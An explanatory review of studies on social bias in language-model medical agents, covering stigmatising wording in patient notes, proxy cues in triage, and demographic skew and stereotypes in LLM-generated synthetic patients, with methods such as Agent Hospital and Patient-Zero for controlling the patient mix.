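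The researchers also compared stigmatizing phrases with more neutral ones. The stigmatizing phrase did more harm every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But in the examples that UT Southwestern gives, the paired phrases state different facts. One pair sets "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" against "17 visits in the past 12 months", a plain count of visits that the first phrase doesn't mention. Another sets opioid use disorder under treatment against heroin injected that day, which is a different and arguably more dangerous medical situation. Some of the extra harm may therefore come from how the models interpret these facts rather than from any insult in the wording.

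### Labels that carry real information

One could argue that the models are right to use such labels. Someone who has come to the emergency department 17 times in a year, and gone home each time, may be less likely than a first-time visitor to be seriously ill today. If so, ignoring the label would make triage worse.

Death rates seem to count against this defence. In *Frequent Users of Hospital Emergency Departments in Korea Characterized by Claims Data*, 11.6% of frequent visitors died, compared with 3.5% of occasional ones. The frequent visitors were about 12 years older on average, which explains some of the gap. *Characterizing people with frequent emergency department visits and substance use*, a Canadian study in which everyone used substances, reported mortality of 9.3% among the most frequent visitors, 6.6% among moderately frequent ones and 4.3% among the rest. On these figures,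 a model that gives frequent visitors lower priority is adjusting in the wrong direction.

However, these studies count deaths per patient, while triage happens at each visit. Suppose one person has a 10% chance of dying within a year and makes ten emergency visits, while another has a 3% chance and makes one. If each death follows an emergency visit and the risk is spread evenly, the first person's risk is about 1% per visit and the second person's is 3%. The frequent visitor is in worse health but is less likely to be in danger at any given visit. High mortality is a good reason not to dismiss frequent visitors, but it does not determine who should be seen first.

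Jarrett and colleagues get closer to an answer because they know who deteriorated after a particular visit. For the patients in their pairs, the model chose correctly from the clinical facts alone but wrongly once the label was added. But as Alexander describes the test, the researchers added the label only to patients who got worse, so the test could not reveal any benefit from using it.

Suppose that one patient in each of 100 pairs is labelled a frequent visitor, and that this patient is the one who deteriorates in 30 of the pairs. A model that always puts the other patient first would be right 70 times and wrong 30 times. A test restricted to pairs in which the labelled patient deteriorated would find all 30 errors and none of the 70 correct choices.

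Outcome data can resolve this if researchers leave each label on the patients who had it. They can then run the model on the same pairs with and without the label and count how often it picks the patient who deteriorated. If the count is higher without the label, the label misleads the model. If the count is lower, the label carries information, and the hospital has to decide whether the gain in accuracy justifies the harm to frequent visitors who are seriously ill. The outcomes need to be ones that staff would notice in any patient, because a record of deterioration that depends on who got a test would bring back the label bias described earlier.

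Another way to separate information from tone is to use physicians' judgments. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to make patients' descriptions more colourful or more hesitant and anxious, and to change or remove the patient's sex in other versions. Physicians and five models then decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. The researchers treated the majority view of three physicians who read the original text as the correct answer.

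GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority view on 91.7% of the original texts, slightly more often than individual physicians did. Colourful language cut GPT-4o's accuracy by about 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by about 16. In case some rewrites had accidentally changed the medical content, the researchers then kept only cases in which the physicians' majority gave the same answer before and after the rewrite. In these cases, accuracy on whether the patient needed a visit still fell by 0.2 points for MedGemma-27B, 6.0 for GPT-4o and 16.3 for Qwen2.5-32B, averaged over the changes in tone and sex.

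The study kept only cases in which the physicians' majority view was stable, so the physicians were bound to look steady, and the result cannot show that they are less easily swayed than the models. It does show that the models changed their advice where most physicians saw no reason to. The models already leaned towards unnecessary care, and the rewrites often made them lean further. A patient may therefore get too much care if they sound emotional, or too little if their doctor sounds sceptical. All five models are older than most of those that Huang and colleagues tested.

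### Indirect cues

Some details that influence an agent neither insult the patient nor state the patient's identity. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested 32 such details on 220 emergency records. Each detail had a favourable and an unfavourable version, such as a patient who "consistently attends medical appointments" and one with "a history of missed appointments". GPT-4o mini rated the urgency of each record with the favourable version, with the unfavourable version, and with neither.

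The two versions led to significantly different average ratings for three quarters of the cues. Chance alone would produce one or two significant differences in 32 comparisons. Other cues moved the rating in the same direction in both versions, so for those cues the model was reacting to the topic rather than to what the sentence meant.

Not all of these shifts are errors. Zhang tried to exclude medically relevant cues, but the list still includes discharge from hospital within the past two weeks and fear of a violent partner, both of which a triage nurse would want to know about. The study is also small, with one model and 220 records. It mainly gives an example of how a racial gap can arise in an agent that does not use race.

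The example concerns ambulances. The model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severe illness. In the hospital's records, White patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients with the same urgency score. If a cue has the same effect on every patient, the gap it creates between two groups is

G = (q₁ − q₂) × s

where q₁ and q₂ are the shares of each group whose records contain the cue and s is the shift that it causes. Suppose 40% of White patients and 30% of equally ill Black patients come by ambulance, and the cue raises urgency by 0.3 levels. White patients will then rank 0.03 levels more urgent on average. Zhang did not measure the actual gap, but the mechanism needs only the two facts the study reports.

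The same formula applies to stigmatising language. Himmelstein and colleagues found that the share of notes containing it was 0.67 percentage points higher for Black patients. If one such note lowered a model's treatment score by 20 points, the average racial gap would be about 0.13 points. Almost any audit that compares averages would miss that gap, even though each affected patient would lose 20 points. The frequent-visitor label is more unevenly spread. In the Korean study, 31.9% of frequent visitors were on Medical Aid, the public programme for people with low incomes, compared with 9.4% of occasional visitors. A model that penalises frequent visits will therefore penalise poor patients more often, even if its output doesn't change when their income or insurance is stated.

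### Longer reasoning and neutral rewriting

Huang and colleagues tested two remedies that need no new training. For each condition they used the model that had shown the most bias, so the test was hard and its results are a poor guide to how a typical model would respond.

One remedy was to let the model reason for longer before answering. In the main experiment, the researchers had switched reasoning off or, where that was impossible, set it to the minimum. Raising it to a high or maximum setting reduced the loss of care but did not eliminate it, and the benefit shrank as the number of stigmatizing phrases grew. For Gemini and the cirrhosis case, almost no benefit remained when the record contained the most phrases. Since many hospitals would run an agent with reasoning switched on, the main results probably overstate the bias those hospitals would see.

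The other remedy was to have the model rewrite the note first, then make its decision from its own rewritten version. The model received definitions of doubt, blame and maligning, with instructions to paraphrase such language, keep every relevant clinical fact and add nothing. This worked less well than longer reasoning. Neither remedy improved the questionnaire scores much.

Huang and colleagues conclude that models are influenced by stigmatizing language that they cannot reliably recognise. But models can be trained to detect it. Sethi and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to identify stigmatizing notes about substance use, and it was 97.2% accurate on held-out notes and 97.9% accurate on notes from another health system. However, many of those notes contained set terms such as "etoh abuse", which are easier to spot than a sceptical "insists". Huang and colleagues decided against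 using a second model as a filter because they thought hospitals would find it impractical, so a trained filter might still do better than a model correcting its own input.

Rewriting may also have failed because it cannot restore missing information. In the neutral obesity note, the patient "did not have time to attend" an exercise class, while in the stigmatizing one he "no-showed". A model that must not add information can change "no-showed" to "did not attend", but it cannot recover the reason, so even a perfect paraphrase would give the patient less of an excuse than the neutral note did.

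An agent trained on synthetic patients with every group well represented and every diagnosis correct would still have to advise on a real patient whose doctor wrote "noncompliant". The Agent Hospital proposal concerns the mix of patients, and a balanced mix might not teach an agent to discount a doctor's irritation. To teach it that, a developer would also have to vary the wording of the synthetic notes while keeping the correct treatment the same. Huang and colleagues call for fine-tuning against stigmatizing language but did not try it. No training could give the agent the reason a patient missed an appointment if the doctor never wrote it down.

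## What patients does a language model invent when nobody sets the mix?

A developer who wants synthetic patients needs a generator to produce them, and the obvious choice is another LLM. This remedy is partly circular, because the synthetic patients are meant to free an agent from the bias in ordinary medical text, but the LLM that writes them was trained on the same kind of text. If it makes nearly all its heart attack patients men, an agent trained on its cases will get few examples of women having heart attacks.

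A set of invented patients can go wrong in two ways. The proportions are wrong if the generator gives a disease to too many or too few patients from some group. The content is stereotyped if the generator describes one group's patients differently for no medical reason, for example by adding drug use to the notes of Black patients. For a disease d, the probability of inventing a patient from group g with details x is

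P(g, x | d) = P(g | d) × P(x | g, d)

A developer who sets the number of patients from each group corrects P(g | d) but does not change P(x | g, d), the details that the model attaches to each group.

### From GPT-4 to reasoning models

Zack and colleagues ran the first large test of the mix of patients a model invents in 2024, alongside their tests of GPT-4's diagnoses and treatment advice. They asked GPT-4 for short cases of 18 conditions, without specifying the patients' demographics, and compared the results with US statistics. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, the evaluation of Chinese models mentioned earlier, summarises their findings. GPT-4 wrote too many cases about men for conditions that are about as common in women, such as COVID-19. It generally wrote too few about Hispanic and Asian patients, though it exaggerated the link between Asian patients and hepatitis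 B.

Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the test with two models that reason before answering, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model wrote 1,000 cases for each of the 18 conditions, 36,000 in all. For each group, the researchers calculated

error = share of invented patients − share of real patients

and called an error significant if it was larger than 20 percentage points in either direction. A condition failed on race if at least one racial group had an error that large.

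The HIV results show how the threshold works. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven older open models in a similar way, using statistics in which 41.7% of US patients with HIV are Black. Yi-34B made 95.6% of its HIV patients Black, an error of 53.9 points, so it would fail. Qwen-7B made 59.8% of its HIV patients Black, an error of 18.1 points, so it would pass even though it overstates the real share by more than two fifths.

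| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions with a significant error for race | 12 of 18 (67%) | 14 of 18 (78%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |
| Conditions with a significant error for gender | 12 of 18 (67%) | 10 of 18 (56%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| Median error for Black patients | +15 points | +44 points | +31 points |

The counts differ by only a few conditions, and Docking and colleagues took GPT-4's figures from the earlier paper instead of running the model again. The table is therefore weak evidence that reasoning makes the problem worse, but it gives no sign that reasoning solves it. The median error for Black patients, however, rose a good deal. Both newer models greatly overrepresented Black patients in conditions that doctors associate with them, such as lupus and high blood pressure.

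A threshold in percentage points also allows large relative errors for small groups. In the statistics that Huang, Wu and colleagues used, women are 18.9% of US patients with HIV. Qwen-14B wrote 1,000 HIV records, and one of them described a woman. That error of 18.8 points would pass. The median error for Asian patients was less than 5 points in both reasoning models, but an error of 5 points can mean that a group making up 5% of patients has disappeared.

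### Why the same patient keeps coming back

Docking and colleagues read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 of its cases. The model often chose a patient's group on the grounds that the disease was "more prevalent in" that group, but cited no figures. The researchers suggest that models may write a typical patient instead of drawing one at random from the population.

A textbook author who needs one patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common in Black Americans, might reasonably make the patient Black. But a model that makes the same choice in a thousand cases overstates the share of patients who are Black. Ahsan and colleagues found this pattern in OLMo, the model whose activations they patched. It made 69% of its sarcoidosis patients Black, compared with 37.6% in US studies, and 74% of its hepatitis B patients Asian, compared with 21.1%. An agent that trains on these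 cases learns an exaggerated link between race and disease, whether the model was prejudiced or misunderstood the request.

Language models can greatly exaggerate the share of men among heart patients. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-4o each write 15,000 cases covering 15 heart and blood vessel conditions. GPT-4 made 90% of its heart failure patients men, when the real share is about half. It overrepresented men in 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. GPT-4o overrepresented men in 11 conditions, by an average of 19 points, and women in the other four, but it still made 93% of its heart attack patients men, compared with 61% in US data.

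The sampling settings might seem to explain this. Developers choose a temperature, a number that controls how random a model's output is, and a temperature below 1 makes likely words even likelier. If the model would choose a man with probability p at temperature 1, then at temperature T it chooses one with probability

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Krieger and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7. If GPT-4o's underlying probability had matched the real 61%, and a single word had determined the patient's gender, this setting would have raised the share of men to only about 65%. The remaining 28 points most likely come from probabilities that already favored men too heavily before the temperature was applied.

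The researchers also gave GPT-4o notes from 50 real patients with the gender switched. It ranked the correct diagnosis significantly lower for women in eight cases and for men in three. This fits the idea that a model which seldom generates female patients with heart disease also tends to miss the disease in women, but no study has yet tested that link directly.

Telling a model to follow the statistics does not seem to be enough. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) instructed five models to assign race according to real US distributions and to avoid stereotypes. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 each wrote 100 cases for each of ten diseases, and all five deviated significantly from the real distribution for every disease. The χ² statistic for this deviation would average about 4 if the models had drawn patients at random from the real shares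 of five racial groups. The models' averages ranged from 152 for GPT-4.1 to 211 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A likely reason is that each request produces one patient, and the model has no access to the patients it has already written. For 40% of its patients to be Black, each request would need a 40% chance of producing a Black patient, but the model apparently defaults to the typical patient every time. Docking and colleagues suggest showing the model its earlier cases, but they did not test this.

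### Model size and blank fields

Huang, Wu and colleagues tested whether larger models are more biased by having seven models from the Qwen, Llama 2 and Yi families generate 140,000 synthetic health records covering 20 diseases. They conclude that larger models write more complete records but have stronger gender and racial biases, though they report that the trend for gender was not statistically significant.

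Part of the trend arises because the smaller models often left out the patient's gender. The researchers counted those records in the total, which lowers the shares of both men and women. The last column of this table shows men's share of patients with high blood pressure, counting only the records that state a gender. Among real patients, that share is 52.2%.

| Model | Men, as a share of all records | No gender stated | Men, as a share of records that state gender |
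|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B | 46.8% | 8.8% | 51.3% |
| Qwen-7B | 92.6% | 2.4% | 94.9% |
| Qwen-14B | 97.3% | 1.0% | 98.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 84.8% | 0.3% | 85.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 95.7% | 0.1% | 95.8% |
| Yi-6B | 81.0% | 14.3% | 94.5% |
| Yi-34B | 93.8% | 1.2% | 94.9% |

In the Yi family, the difference between the two sizes almost vanishes, shrinking from 21 points to about 6 for COVID-19. In the Qwen family, the jump from the smallest model to the others is real, but the smallest model is not a good generator either. Only about 58% of its HIV records that state a gender describe men, compared with 81% in reality. It seems to have learned less about who gets which disease, so it has fewer demographic differences to exaggerate.

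The direction of the gender error depended mainly on the disease. The larger models made nearly all patients women for diseases that mostly affect women, such as lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. They made most patients men for diseases that mostly affect men, and also for those that affect both equally. Huntington's disease is equally common in women and men, yet the largest model in each family made between 75% and 91% of the patients men. The models differed on depression, where 63% of real patients are women. Qwen-14B made 98.5% of the patients women, while Yi-34B made only 44.3% women.

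Errors about race were less predictable. Yi-6B underrepresented Black patients by an average of 17 points, while Yi-34B overrepresented them by 15. Among generated patients with high blood pressure, 1.1% were Black with Yi-6B and 77.2% with Yi-34B, compared with about 15% in reality. A developer therefore cannot measure one model's errors and apply the same correction to another, even one from the same family.

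### Income, education and ethnicity

Most of these studies looked only at race and gender. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* also covers education, income and insurance. Its authors asked three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, for cases of high blood pressure, diabetes and hepatitis B, and compared the 8,289 usable ones with national surveys. These are the results for diabetes:

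| Share of diabetes patients | National data | Qwen | Ernie | Baichuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic minority | 7.5% | 20.2% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Low education | 45.5% | 14.9% | 84.1% | 27.0% |
| Low income | 43.2% | 13.2% | 61.1% | 23.1% |

Ernie's typical diabetes patient had little education and a low income, while Qwen's was educated and better off. Agents trained on these two sets of patients would learn opposite associations between poverty and diabetes. Baichuan wrote no cases about ethnic minorities for any of the three diseases.

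Averaging across models can hide these errors. Together, the three models described about 42% of diabetes patients as having little education, close to the national figure, and the pooled comparison found no significant bias in education for diabetes. A developer who combined cases from several generators could likewise get the right overall share. But about two thirds of the patients with little education would then come from Ernie, and an agent might learn Ernie's writing habits as if they were facts about those patients.

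### Stating the patient's gender

In *Women do not have heart attacks!* (2025), the French researchers Ducel, Hiebel and colleagues tested a simple remedy by fine-tuning seven open models on 2,048 French clinical cases, with men and women in nearly equal numbers. The models then wrote 21,000 cases of ten disorders from prompts that listed clinical findings to include. A third of the prompts also described the patient as a man, a third described the patient as a woman, and a third left gender out.

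When the prompt didn't specify gender, 64.4% of the cases the models wrote described men and 33.5% described women. The rest were neutral or ambiguous. For heart attacks, the models wrote 8.1 male cases for each female case, although the real ratio in France is about 1.5 to 1. For depression, they wrote 1.8 male cases for each female case, although two thirds of real patients are women.

The training prompts stated the patient's gender, so the models were learning to follow an instruction about gender rather than choose one themselves. The results therefore don't establish that balanced training data fail to produce balanced patients. French grammar may also play a part, because writers can use the masculine word "patient" for someone whose gender they don't know, and the researchers identified gender from grammatical forms. The sampling settings may have contributed too. The researchers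 used a temperature of 1, which does not exaggerate an imbalance, but they also limited the models to the most likely words that together made up 90% of the probability, which can rule out the less likely gender altogether.

Ducel and colleagues recommend stating the patient's gender in the prompt as the fairest approach, because the developer then decides how many women and men there are. About 88% of the cases matched the stated gender. In most of the others, the model overrode the instruction. It did so least for osteoporosis (6.5% of cases) and most for breast cancer (23.8%), usually by turning a man into a woman, so a request for equal numbers of men and women with breast cancer produced about twice as many women as men. Men do get breast cancer, and they are often diagnosed late, so a developer might particularly want those cases.

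Developers can catch most of these failures by checking gender with a program, discarding the mismatches and asking the model again. The researchers used a similar program, which was right for 98% of a sample of 350 cases.

A developer can use gendered prompts to control the proportions of men and women, but still has to decide which proportions are right. Ducel and colleagues object to equal numbers because some diseases are more common in one sex. They also object to copying real statistics, because doctors sometimes overlook heart attacks in women and depression in men, so the recorded proportions are wrong. This is the label bias described earlier, and a generator that matched the records would reproduce it.

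### Stereotypes inside the case

The experiments described so far mainly counted patients. Ducel and colleagues also searched their cases for deaths, which occurred in 44.2% of those about women and 36.7% of those about men, but the difference did not appear to be significant. The disorders also differed between the women's and men's cases, and that alone could produce such a gap. To isolate stereotyped content, researchers have to fix the mix of patients and see what the model adds.

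To generate British mental health records for *Almost Clinical*, Sharoff, Baker and colleagues (2026) built 12,960 patient outlines from every combination of a set list of ages, diagnoses, treatments and other details. A third of the patients were White British and two thirds were Afro-Caribbean, with identical outlines apart from ethnicity. Two small open models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, turned each outline into four kinds of document, including a referral letter and a care plan.

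Marijuana appeared 25 times in Llama's documents about White British patients and 1,189 times in those about Afro-Caribbean patients. There were twice as many Afro-Caribbean patients, so it appeared about 24 times as often per patient. Cocaine appeared 259 and 1,857 times, or 3.6 times as often per Afro-Caribbean patient. In Mistral's documents, marijuana appeared only 1.5 times as often per Afro-Caribbean patient, so the size of the stereotype depends heavily on the model. These figures count words, not patients, and Llama sometimes repeated whole passages. Llama's Afro-Caribbean documents contained only about three mentions of marijuana per hundred documents, so a reviewer who read a few dozen could easily miss the pattern. The researcher who checked a sample, a professor of mental health nursing, found the patients mostly realistic.

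Generators can also add the kind of wording that sways an agent. One outline described a 25-year-old Afro-Caribbean woman with bipolar disorder and chronic pain, whom a hospital had detained under the Mental Health Act. Mistral added that her "compliance with the treatment plan was inconsistent", although nothing in the outline suggested this. One example can't establish that her ethnicity was the reason, but it shows that a synthetic record can contain wording that blames a patient even though no real doctor wrote it.

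Other social details may carry stereotypes too. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) examined how models link gender with 13 other social details in patient notes and identified occupation as the most notable.

Fixing the proportions would not remove the stereotype. If a developer used this Llama model to write equal numbers of White British and Afro-Caribbean patients, marijuana would still be mentioned 24 times as often for the Afro-Caribbean patients as for the White British ones. If a training set had too few Afro-Caribbean patients and the developer used the model to add more, the new patients would add the stereotype to the training set.

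The content of invented patients can also be wrong in ways that do not match a familiar stereotype. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four inexpensive models fill in a depression questionnaire, scored from 0 to 24, as patients from 120 combinations of race, gender identity, income and relationship status. Keough asked for the same number of patients from each combination and told the models to answer according to the statistical likelihood of symptoms, so any error had to be in the answers.

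Every group that Keough could compare with US survey data scored too high, by 2.8 to 5.5 points. Some of the excess may arise because the prompts described a screening visit, and people who see a doctor have more symptoms than the general public. About half the excess remained in a comparison with primary care patients. The models also exaggerated the effect of income. Invented low-income patients scored 4.75 points higher than high-income ones. The gap in the survey was 2.0 points, or about 3.3 if the low-income group includes only people on Medicaid, to match the invented patients. Black adults in the survey scored 0.33 points higher than White adults, but the invented patients showed no significant difference between the two groups.

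Almost all the individual answers looked plausible. Only 2.7% of the patients with high scores had answers that broke a basic rule for diagnosing depression. The problem appeared only when Keough looked at the patients as a population. About one US adult in 170 has a score in the severe range, so a group of 14,400 should include about 85. None of the 14,400 non-transgender patients the models wrote had a severe score, while 16 of the 14,400 transgender patients did. An agent that learned from these cases would have examples of severe depression only in transgender people, and changing the number of patients from each group would not correct that.

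## How can the mix of generated patients be controlled?

An LLM left to choose patients' characteristics keeps generating the typical patient, so a developer who wants a particular mix has to control it outside the LLM. Usually, an ordinary program draws each patient's characteristics at random, in proportions the developer has set, before the LLM writes anything. The developer's chosen mix of patient groups, diseases and outcomes is called the target distribution.

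Lehmann and Werthebach (2026), in *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction*, generate German hospital discharge letters to test software that removes personal details from medical records. Their program draws dozens of characteristics for each letter, and Gemini 3.7 Flash then writes the text. To test what the draw contributes, they also asked the model for letters without it. All 100 of these letters described cardiology patients, who had 14 different ages instead of 61. The variety of surnames fell from the equivalent of about 92 equally common names to about 9.

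The draw controls only the characteristics it covers. When the program did not supply a patient's age, the model sometimes made one up, and 47 of the 88 mistakes that a second LLM caught involved ages. Lehmann and Werthebach also wanted the letters to be varied, not realistic, so their mix would not suit training a doctor agent.

### How Agent Hospital trains its doctors

In Agent Hospital, Li and colleagues build each patient outwards from a disease:

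1. The developers choose one of 339 diseases, which belong to 21 clinical departments.
2. An LLM reads a description of the disease and invents the patient's name, sex and age. For shingles, it might choose an age of 55.
3. The LLM adds a medical history that fits, such as an earlier case of chickenpox.
4. It writes the symptoms, taking everything so far into account.
5. It writes the test reports.
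6. A separate agent checks the whole record against medical knowledge.

The disease descriptions come from Baidu Health, a Chinese online medical encyclopedia. Because the disease is chosen before the patient is generated, the developers know the correct diagnosis without paying a doctor to label the case.

A doctor agent sees the patient's history and symptoms but not the disease. It chooses tests, makes a diagnosis and recommends a treatment, usually from a list of options for its department. If its answer is correct, the case goes into the case base. If the answer is wrong, the agent compares it with the correct one and writes a rule in plain language to avoid repeating the mistake. The rule enters the experience base only if it leads to correct answers when the agent tries it out.

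For each new patient, the agent looks up the most similar cases and the most relevant rules. To measure similarity, a program turns each text into a long list of numbers, u or v, and calculates

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

This is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction, which usually means the texts have similar content. On exam questions, the agents did best with three cases and four rules.

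Li and colleagues trained the agents on 20,000 synthetic patients per department and tested them on 200 others. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 77.0% to 95.3%, and the share of correctly chosen tests rose from 66.1% to 98.8%. Most of the improvement came early, but the cardiology agent got noticeably worse for a while after about 12,000 patients, perhaps because it had stored some unhelpful rules.

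These test patients came from the same generator as the training patients, so the agents may partly have learned patterns specific to that generator. MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions, is a more independent test. The stored cases and rules raised accuracy on it from 58.3% to 74.3% with GPT-3.5, from 88.2% to 92.2% with GPT-4o, and from 95.1% to 96.2% with o1-preview. The gains were smaller for stronger LLMs, which already answered most questions correctly. Li and colleagues broke down their results by department and by exam, but not by patient group.

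*OpenHospital* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a later simulated hospital from another team, suggests that the difficulty of the patients also affects how much accuracy improves with training. Its patients included some with rare diseases and some with two diseases at once. Over about 11,000 training patients, diagnostic accuracy rose from 48% to 57%, half the gain in Agent Hospital. The comparison is rough because the two systems used different LLMs and tasks. OpenHospital also takes personal characteristics as inputs, mainly to vary how patients talk.

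### What a different mix can change

The LLM behind an Agent Hospital doctor never changes, so a different mix of patients can affect the agent only through the case base and the experience base. Any bias the LLM learned in pretraining, such as a tendency to overlook heart attacks in women or to distrust a patient whose notes contain "noncompliant", remains. These stores can counteract it only by giving the LLM better examples when it makes a decision.

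In Li and colleagues' example, the agent diagnoses shingles with the help of a rule in its experience base that people over 50 are likely to get it. An agent trained on GPT-4o's unguided heart attack patients, nearly all of them men, could write a similar rule about men and heart attacks. If more of the patients were women, it would have less basis for that rule.

The case base is less straightforward, because it keeps only the patients whom the agent got right. If the generator produces n patients from a group and the agent succeeds with a share s of them, the case base gains

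stored cases = n × s

Suppose the generator produces 1,000 men and 1,000 women with heart attacks, and the agent correctly diagnoses 900 of the men and 600 of the women. The stored cases would then be 60% men and 40% women. The agent can still learn rules from the 400 women it misdiagnosed, but only if those rules pass their trial. A developer could generate more women until the stored numbers match, but the added cases would mostly be ones the agent already finds easy. This effect follows from Li and colleagues' design, but they did not measure it.

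Similarity search also limits how much extra patients can help. The added women need to have different symptoms, so that a new patient is likely to resemble at least one of them. An agent that retrieves three cases gains no more from three copies of the same woman than from one.

A developer can also change the LLM's parameters by fine-tuning it on synthetic patients. The mix of patients then influences the LLM more directly. In the experiment with planted shortcuts, about 2,000 synthetic cases were enough to create a bias.

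### Drawing the patient before writing the case

In Agent Hospital's basic method, an LLM still picks the patient's age and sex, although it consults an encyclopedia first. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Zero*, give that choice to a program. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on Agent Hospital. Their generator has four stages:

1. **Outline.** An LLM condenses medical information about a disease into a standard form, including how mild, moderate and severe cases differ and which findings would be incompatible.
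2. **Profile.** A program draws the patient's characteristics, and the LLM writes a background to match.
3. **Symptoms.** The LLM describes when the symptoms began and how they developed.
4. **Test results.** The LLM writes specific measurements, such as a haemoglobin level of 8.5 g/dL instead of "low haemoglobin".

Fixed rules and an LLM checker check each stage, and the generator rewrites any part that fails. In one draft, a 76-year-old man was supposed to have mild colorectal cancer, but the generator gave him weight loss, fatigue and anaemia. The checker rejected the draft because these signs suggested more serious disease.

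The second stage controls the mix. Lai and colleagues write it as

v ~ ∏ₖ P(vₖ | O, D) × 1[v is valid]

In this formula, v is the patient's full list of characteristics, and each vₖ is one block of that list. One block covers biology and demographics, including age, sex and ethnicity. Another covers social circumstances such as income, education and place of residence, and a third covers habits such as smoking and drinking. O is the disease outline, and D is the set of frequencies, called priors, that the developers have chosen. The last term is 1 if the combination of characteristics is possible and 0 if it is not. When it is 0, the program discards the patient and draws again.

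As written, the formula multiplies the blocks together, so the program draws them independently once the disease is fixed. This matters for fairness because the program can match how common each characteristic is (the marginal distributions) and still get wrong how common each combination is (the joint distribution). In Lai and colleagues' reference population, 39.9% of patients have a low income and 14.3% are Hispanic. If the program draws income and ethnicity independently, about 5.7% of generated patients will be both, whatever the real overlap.

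Discarding impossible patients can also shift the mix. Suppose a program draws sex and pregnancy independently, with half the patients women and 10% of patients pregnant, and then discards the pregnant men. Of every 100 patients drawn, 95 remain, of whom 50 (52.6%) are women and only 5 (5.3%) are pregnant. The program can avoid this shift by drawing sex first and then drawing pregnancy only for women, at a rate that gives the intended total. Lai and colleagues combine some conditional draws of this kind with their rejection rules.

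Most of those rules are medical common sense. A patient with an ovarian disease must have ovaries, body mass index must match height and weight, and treatment cannot begin before diagnosis. An abnormal blood test is acceptable if the disease would cause it.

Drawing habits in advance also leaves the LLM less room for stereotypes. If the program has already set whether a patient smokes or drinks, the LLM does not have to guess this from the patient's ethnicity. But the list of habits does not include cannabis or cocaine, the drugs that Llama mentioned far more often for Afro-Caribbean patients. The checks look for medical contradictions within one record, so a stereotype that is medically possible in each record would pass all of them.

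### Checking the generator against its own targets

Lai and colleagues compared 200 generated patients with a reference population of 2,000 that they had simulated from their priors. For nine characteristics, including sex, ethnicity, income and smoking, they calculated

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

None of the nine differed significantly from the reference, and a test that combined them gave a p-value of 0.86. For example, 39.0% of the generated patients had a low income, compared with 39.9% in the reference, and 17.0% were Hispanic, compared with 14.3%.

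The result is good evidence that the program roughly follows its instructions, but it doesn't show that the instructions are right, because the reference came from the same priors. Lai and colleagues warn against treating the match as full equivalence to real patients. The sample was also small. With 200 patients and a target of 14.3%, this kind of test would reliably detect only errors of about seven percentage points or more, so a group could be missing nearly half its patients without the test clearly showing it.

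To examine combinations, the researchers generated 5,000 patients and compared disease rates within them:

| Disease | Lower-risk patients | Higher-risk patients |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 3.7% (young or not obese) | 23.6% (old and obese) |
| Lung disease | 12.2% (young smokers) | 46.1% (old smokers) |
| Fatty liver or liver dysfunction | 6.8% (lean non-drinkers) | 61.7% (obese drinkers) |

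The differences are in the expected direction, so the generator does more than match each characteristic separately. But the analysis did not compare the size of the differences with real rates, so an agent could still learn a badly exaggerated risk from these patients. The analysis also did not cover ethnicity or income, where a wrong combination is most likely to be unfair.

Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the generated patients, and its accuracy on 200 MedQA questions rose from 61% to 85%, about the same as after training on real records (83.5%). Such an exam score could rise with almost any mix of patient groups, so developers can't use it to choose a mix.

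### Three possible targets

A mix of patients has two parts that a developer can set separately. One is the share of patients from each group, P(g). The other is how common the disease is within each group, P(d | g). Together they determine how many patients have each combination of group and disease:

P(g, d) = P(g) × P(d | g)

The first part of the mix has **equal numbers per group**, to give the agent enough examples of people who are underrepresented in ordinary records. *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called FairPlay, which uses real records to generate more patients from such groups. A developer has to decide whether to equalise the groups overall or within each disease. Equal numbers of men and women with breast cancer would provide plenty of male cases, but would also suggest that half of all breast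 cancer patients are men.

The second part is **true disease frequency per group**. Each disease is as common in each group as it is in reality, so the agent can learn differences that doctors rightly use. The groups can still be equal in size overall. A generator that starts from the disease needs the share of patients with that disease who belong to each group, which can be calculated with Bayes' rule. If a disease affects 20% of men and 5% of women, and half of all patients are men, then men must make up 80% of the patients with that disease. If men made up only 50%, the disease would look equally common in both sexes.

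**Counterfactual pairs with the same correct answer** set both parts at once. If the correct test or treatment is the same for the rich and the poor version of every case, using income doesn't help the agent find the answer. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) includes a tool that uses an LLM to swap the patient's gender in synthetic notes, to test whether summaries of the notes change. A developer could use the same technique to produce training pairs.

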